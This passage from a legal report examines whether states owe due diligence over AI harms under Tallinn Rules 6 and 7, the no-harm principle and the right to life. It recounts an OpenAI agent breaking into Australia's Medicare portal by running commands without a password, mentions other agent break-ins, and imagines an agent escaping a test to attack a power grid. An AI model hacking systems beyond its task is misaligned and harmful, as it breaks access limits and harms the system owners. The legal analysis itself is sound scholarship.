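Rule 6 refers to "cyber operations" in the plural, which offers some support for adding up the harm from several operations. This seems reasonable when one group in one country runs a campaign against one victim state and the host state knows about the campaign. The case is much weaker when thousands of unrelated criminals misuse the same hosted model, because there is no common campaign for the host state to know about or end. The victim state's real complaint would be about regulation, namely that the host state had not made the provider adopt better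 safeguards.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the government agency Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data. It had found a way to run commands on the server without a password, and used this to read parts of internal program files, list other files, and create and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, deleted data or kept its access.

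OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public. The agency noticed the email a day and a half later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

No court or government has published an assessment of this incident under Rules 6 and 7, so the following application of the rules to the reported facts is this report's own.

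The territorial element is probably met, with the United States as the host state. OpenAI's American nationality is not the test, and its agents may run on servers elsewhere. On the Dutch view, it would be enough if the people carrying out the activity were in the United States. Australia would have to prove that either the servers or those people were there.

It is doubtful that the agent violated Australia's rights. Jensen notes that states have not treated espionage in itself as a violation of sovereignty, even when it takes place or has effects in another state. The agent mostly read files. If an American intelligence service had done the same, many governments would call it spying, which they forbid in their own laws but do not regard as a breach of international law. The agent also created a test file, but this altered the government server only trivially. It does not seem to have interrupted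 any governmental function, since the government itself later closed the portal and moved the data. The lack of intent adds to the doubt. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles stressed that nobody had asked the agent to break in.

The harm was not serious enough. Marles said the information was "not particularly sensitive" and had since become public, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that three other government systems were potentially compromised. Proof of serious damage to one of them would change this assessment.

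There is no public evidence that the American government knew of the breach in June. OpenAI says it learned of the breach only in August, while reviewing "misaligned model activity" (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). It is no easier to show constructive knowledge, meaning that the government should have known. The break-in at Hugging Face, which might have alerted officials, happened a month later, and OpenAI's hijacking of the German website was not yet public.

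The remaining requirement is to take feasible measures, and the operation was already over by the time anybody knew of it. If OpenAI told American officials in August, Austria's standard might have required them to warn Australia, but there is no evidence that OpenAI told them. On the known facts, the United States did not breach either rule. OpenAI's slow and careless notice does not change this, because due diligence binds states, not companies.

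Albanese complained about the incident to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ordered an urgent review and sought advice on whether to refer the matter to the federal police. He also said the incident would inform Australia's planned AI legislation. In public, at least, Australia did not treat the incident as a dispute with the United States. An appeal to due diligence would have fitted badly with Australia's 2020 position, under which a state is expected to act only if it is aware of a wrongful act and able to end it.

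### A hospital system and a silent host

The result is different if the harm is grave and the host state knows about it. Suppose an agent run by a company in State A disables the computers of State B's public hospitals, and disables them again whenever staff restore them. State B traces the commands to a data centre in State A and sends State A's government the times and network addresses, but State A does nothing. *Domestic and international approaches to combating ransomware* (van Benthem and Radu, 2026) considers a similar scenario, in which the victim is a healthcare provider and the host state refuses to cooperate.

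The harm is clearly serious, and there is a precedent for its scale. In March 2021 an employee of Ireland's health service opened a malicious spreadsheet, and the resulting ransomware attack disrupted healthcare for months, according to a report for the Scottish Council on Global Affairs, SCGA (2024). If sovereignty is a rule, State B can also point to a violated right, because the agent has disabled equipment on the state's territory and interfered with a public service. However, governments might disagree on whether running hospitals is an inherently governmental function.

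State B has told State A about the operation, so State A is knowingly letting the intrusion continue, even if the company never meant any harm. State A also has the means to act, since a government can usually control a company with a known address, and it can order this one to shut the agent down. Patrick recounts the Sambiaggio case, in which a claims commission accepted that Venezuela, by contrast, had lacked effective means to protect an Italian national from revolutionaries. The commission added that a state may be responsible if it "failed to use promptly and with appropriate force its constituted authority".

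State A is therefore in breach of Rules 6 and 7, assuming that they state binding law, and State B does not have to attribute the agent's conduct to State A. Small changes to the facts could change this result. If State A orders the company to stop the agent within hours, it has done its duty even if the hospitals take months to recover. If the attacker runs a downloaded open-weight model in a third country, State B has to bring its complaint against that country instead. If the agent does all its damage in one night and then stops, State A may still be at fault for refusing to investigate, as in Austria's ransomware example, but State B will struggle to show that the refusal caused the hospitals' losses.

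## Whether states must regulate AI development before harm occurs

Rules 6 and 7 apply once somebody is carrying out a cyber operation or has taken material steps towards one. Some lawyers argue that states must act much earlier, by regulating AI companies before their systems harm anyone abroad. They derive this duty from the Corfu Channel and no-harm principles together, from the no-harm principle alone, or from the right to life.

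### Applying both principles to AI

Coco and Dias, who see cyber due diligence as a patchwork of existing duties, take the same view of AI. *'Handle with Care'* (2024) argues that the Corfu Channel and no-harm principles are general customary law and cover every technology. AI can violate other states' rights, such as when foreign actors exploit recommendation algorithms to spread election disinformation. It can also cause significant harm across borders, such as when a test of AI-powered robots goes wrong. Governments know that these systems are unpredictable. A state must therefore take reasonable care over how anyone in its territory, including a private company, designs, develops and deploys AI.

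The premise about knowledge is the weak point, at least for the Corfu Channel principle, which concerns knowledge of a particular act. Coco and Dias reply that AI's tendency to fail in situations it was not trained for is well documented, so a state may have constructive knowledge of the resulting harm. In their example, State A lets its companies use facial recognition on ethnic groups in State B that the software was not trained to recognise.

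But in that example State A knows which software the companies are using and on whom. A government that lets a company train a general-purpose model does not know who will use it, or against which country. In Corfu Channel, the judges inferred that Albania knew of a particular minefield, and they would probably not have held it responsible if it had known only that somebody might one day mine the strait.

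Most of the evidence in Coco and Dias's 2021 chapter concerns narrow systems, such as a self-driving car that mistakes lines of de-icing salt for lane markings. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are better evidence that governments are on notice, but they mostly show a general risk. A government would come much closer to the knowledge that Corfu Channel requires if it learned that a particular company was again testing hacking agents with a live internet connection.

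International law sometimes requires states to act on a risk before harm occurs. In its 2007 judgment on Bosnia's genocide claim, the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent genocide begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk that genocide will be committed. But that duty comes from the Genocide Convention, not from general international law. The no-harm principle is a more promising basis for a duty to regulate AI development, because it concerns risks from the outset.

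### The no-harm principle and the 2001 articles

The International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) gives the most detailed account of what the no-harm principle requires. Its articles apply to lawful activities that risk causing significant transboundary harm "through their physical consequences". Significant harm is more than detectable but need not be serious. The Commission considers the probability and size of the harm together, so a low probability of disaster can count as much as a high probability of lesser harm.

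A risk exists if a properly informed observer would have recognised it, even if the people running the activity were unaware of it. The state must take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or minimise the risk. It must also keep trying to identify dangerous activities, but it is not responsible for consequences that nobody could have foreseen.

Much of this applies fairly well to the development of advanced AI. The feared disasters may be unlikely but very large, a developer's optimism is no defence, and a government cannot avoid the duty by choosing not to investigate the risks.

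The articles are not a treaty, however, and the UN General Assembly merely took note of them (Pemmaraju 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*). Pemmaraju was the Commission's rapporteur when it completed them. An earlier draft presumed that a state knew the risks of activities in its territory unless there was evidence to the contrary. Developing countries objected, with the Bhopal disaster in mind, because a multinational company may control a plant and understand its dangers far better than the host government does. A country that merely hosts a foreign AI company's data centre could make the same objection. It is less convincing from a government whose own companies build the models and whose experts can test them.

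The limit to physical consequences is harder to overcome. The Commission adopted it to keep the subject manageable and to exclude harm from monetary or socio-economic policies. In its commentary, the Commission says the harm must follow from the physical nature of the activity, not from an intervening policy decision. The articles cover a stockpile of weapons because it might explode by accident, not because a government might fire the weapons in a war.

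If the same distinction applied to AI, the articles would not cover a criminal's decision to use a model to design a pathogen. An agent that escapes from a test and shuts down a foreign power grid is more like the accidental explosion. But the agent does its damage through commands sent over a network, and the Commission wanted a link that operates "in response to a natural law", so on a strict reading the articles do not cover this accident either.

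Coco and Dias reply that the limit applies only to the articles, and that the customary principle behind them is wider. They note that early cases and disputes involved weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda, and that state practice has recognised some non-physical harm, such as anxiety about nuclear damage and the cost of relocating people. They are right that the Commission's drafting choice cannot narrow customary law. Their examples of non-physical harm are less persuasive, because both arise from a physical hazard. They also cite a 1936 convention on broadcasting, but a treaty binds only its parties, and states may have written this one because custom did not go far enough.

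The positions of Costa Rica and Norway give some support to a duty to regulate before harm occurs. Costa Rica applies the no-harm principle in cyberspace even to lawful activities, and Norway extends due diligence to hazardous activities whatever their nature. But both were writing about cyberspace, and neither position amounts to accepting a duty to license AI laboratories. Israel objects that environmental rules suit power plants better than networks. That objection is weaker for AI development, because a large AI company with known data centres resembles a power plant much more than a hijacked router.

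### The climate opinion

In July 2025, the International Court of Justice advised that states have a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system. It called the standard of due diligence "stringent" because of the seriousness of the threat, and said that a state may be responsible if it fails to take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit private companies' emissions. This is close to the legal support that advocates of AI regulation need, because it makes a state answerable for how it regulates lawful private business.

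The court was applying environmental law, however, and could rely on a broad scientific consensus about climate change. Experts still disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. If the standard of diligence rises with the seriousness of a threat, the possible size of an AI disaster is a reason to apply a strict one, but a court would first have to decide that the no-harm principle applies to AI.

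Some governments wanted the court to go further. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, recalls that several states argued for a duty that extends beyond environmental harm and has no threshold of significance. He warns that environmental rules may become distorted if the International Law Commission turns them into general law. One scheme he considers workable would make the no-harm rule the broad foundation and keep the prevention principle, with its significance threshold and impact assessments, within environmental law. AI would then come under the broad rule, but the environmental procedures would not automatically apply to it. Ridings, in a lecture on the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, leaves open whether the court has made it possible to recognise a general customary duty not to harm other states' rights and interests.

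Coco and Dias accept that a state breaches either principle only once harm occurs, and that it breaches the no-harm principle only if it has also failed to pay compensation. On this view, a state should regulate AI beforehand, but a victim could hold it responsible for failing to do so only after the harm. This would be little help in a disaster that nobody could compensate.

The case for a duty that applies before harm occurs is stronger for procedural duties. In 2015, the International Court of Justice found that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road along the San Juan River without first assessing its environmental impact, although Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused it significant harm. If a similar duty applied to AI, a state could breach it before any model had caused harm.

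### Prevention without watching everything

One can object that the Tallinn experts and the CCDCOE found no general duty of prevention, and that several governments reject a duty to monitor networks. UNIDIR notes that the UN experts' 2021 report does not impose one either. In its position in the CCDCOE collection, Australia doubts that a state can reasonably prevent every misuse of its infrastructure.

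States can sometimes prevent cyber harm without monitoring, though Okwori considers monitoring the most important step. A government can require an AI developer to test a model before release without reading the country's internet traffic, just as it can require a chemical plant to install safety valves without inspecting every lorry on the motorway. The objection to general monitoring is sound, but it does not apply to regulating a few known companies.

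Ireland takes a middle position. It accepts that a state must take reasonable and feasible measures if the state is aware of an identifiable risk that people in its jurisdiction intend to carry out seriously harmful cyber activities. This would cover a gang training a model to attack hospitals, but not obviously a company whose AI agent might break into a hospital by mistake, because nobody at the company intends the attack.

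A duty to have adequate laws has older support. In the *Alabama* arbitration, the tribunal criticised Britain for overlooking a neutral state's obligation to amend its laws if they are insufficient. After a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse polluted the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland accepted responsibility for failing to regulate its pharmaceutical industry adequately. Buchan argues in *Cyberspace, Non-State Actors and the Obligation to Prevent Transboundary Harm* that states must have the laws and institutions to prevent and punish malicious acts in cyberspace, and calls this an obligation of result.

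The duty Buchan describes mainly concerns malicious conduct, so a state might satisfy it with a good computer-crime statute and a competent police force. The Sandoz case is closer to AI development because it concerned industrial safety, but it involved chemicals in a river, which again raises the question of whether the no-harm principle applies beyond physical pollution.

### Precaution and the right to life

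*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) concerns human extinction, which it argues existing AI regulation has failed to address. Its argument does not depend on the Tallinn rules, so it would stand even if the United States, Britain and Israel were right that no binding duty of cyber due diligence exists.

One argument for requiring states to regulate AI before harm occurs starts from the premise that AI may cause human extinction. Its proponents accept that there is no scientific consensus on the probability, but say that experts generally agree it is above zero. They invoke the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for postponing action against serious and possibly irreversible harm, and regard it as a general principle of international law that now covers any existential risk. The right to life obliges states to protect people as well as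 to refrain from killing them. Proponents argue that this right, read together with the precautionary principle, requires governments to regulate AI even though the danger is unproven.

The step about precaution is the most doubtful. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact legal scope. In 2011, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, which implies that the process was incomplete. In Pulp Mills, the International Court of Justice said only that a precautionary approach may be relevant to interpreting the river treaty. Both cases concerned the environment. Showing that states have accepted precaution for every existential risk would take much more evidence.

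Precaution also does not determine which measures a government should take. Slowing AI development could arguably cause deaths by delaying new medicines. The best reply is that a government can correct an excessive delay later but cannot reverse an extinction. This is a good reason to take even a small probability of extinction seriously, but it does not settle whether a government should require audits, limit the size of training runs or stop development altogether.

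The right to life may support a more modest duty without relying on precaution. Coco and Dias point out that states must protect people against objectively foreseeable threats, and that AI's known unpredictability cannot excuse inaction. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul that killed people living in the slum beside it. Experts had warned the authorities about the methane two years before. The European Court of Human Rights held that the right to life requires states to regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities. A government would be in a similar position to Turkey's if its own specialists warned it that a particular model could help people make biological weapons. A court would probably leave the government more discretion if the warning were only that superintelligent machines might one day kill everyone,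 because that is less specific.

Another advantage of human rights law is that its duties would apply to a risk of human extinction even if a state owed nothing to foreigners, because extinction threatens the state's own population too. States owe these duties mainly to people within their own jurisdiction, which normally makes them hard to apply to cross-border harm. But the obligations differ between the countries with the leading AI laboratories. The United States is a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, whereas China has signed but not ratified it. Neither is subject to the European Court of Human Rights.

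### What would count as enough care

Coco and Dias list many measures that could show diligence, beginning with impact assessments that cover a system's whole life, from conception to use. Assessors should examine the training data, the system's accuracy, its behaviour in unexpected conditions and how third parties might misuse it. Developers should then build in safeguards, such as an operator override or a threshold at which the system switches itself off. Impartial experts should check the results, and testing should continue as the system changes.

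They also want human oversight, but only by people who understand the system and can realistically intervene. Someone who routinely approves whatever the machine recommends adds little protection. Governments should arrange independent audits, give victims a remedy, and legislate before they authorise AI that may foreseeably affect human rights.

These measures work better as guidance than as law. Coco and Dias say that states "may be required" to adopt them. They also suggest that states avoid machine-learning systems whose decisions nobody can explain, and perhaps return to symbolic programs, whose rules people can read. Applied strictly, that would rule out today's leading models. In *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*, Kreuzer separates binding minimum standards from non-binding best practice, and the measures for AI should be divided the same way. Risk assessment and some enforceable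 power to stop a dangerous activity have the strongest claim to be binding.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is a useful test case. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

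If the United States did have a duty to regulate AI development, the accord would count in its favour, because Coco and Dias recommend outside audits and safety teams may find risks that officials would miss. A government also needs some time to write laws for a new technology.

But the duty would fall on the government, and a voluntary promise does not by itself give officials the power to stop a company that breaks it. The International Law Commission expects states to adopt and implement legislation that incorporates accepted international standards, and to consult the countries at risk, although those countries get no veto. The commitments that Reuters describes do not include government approval before a risky training run or notice to other states. As a permanent arrangement, the accord would therefore probably not satisfy the duty, and certainly not if the standard were as stringent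 as the one for climate change.

The United States itself argued for a demanding standard in the *Alabama* case. It wanted diligence "proportioned to the magnitude of the subject" and to the strength of the state concerned, while Britain proposed the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The Commission thinks the tribunal leaned towards the American definition. Under that definition, a country with several of the world's strongest AI companies would have to do more than most.

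### Whether any state accepts the duty

No government appears to have accepted a customary duty to regulate AI development to protect other states. The American accord is poor evidence of such a duty, since a government that chooses voluntary commitments is not obviously acting out of legal obligation. Just Security makes the much weaker claim that due diligence standards may inform what to expect of states and companies in preventing AI harms.

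States have accepted narrower duties by treaty. Druzin and colleagues describe the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention as the first binding international treaty on the risks of AI. Its parties must keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. However, the convention largely exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, the stage at which advocates of early regulation most want governments to act.

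The law does impose duties at the development stage for weapons. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties, when studying or developing a new weapon, to review whether it would be lawful, and Coco and Dias note that states have recognised that this applies to lethal autonomous weapons. The duty covers a state's own weapons, so it would not require a government to review a company's civilian model.

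Cyber norms may also influence future rules on military AI. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), written for UNIDIR, looks to cyber security for lessons on cooperation, accountability and confidence building that could inform discussions of military AI. The norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations is voluntary. If states applied it to AI, they would still have to agree separately to make it binding and to extend it from the use of AI to its development.
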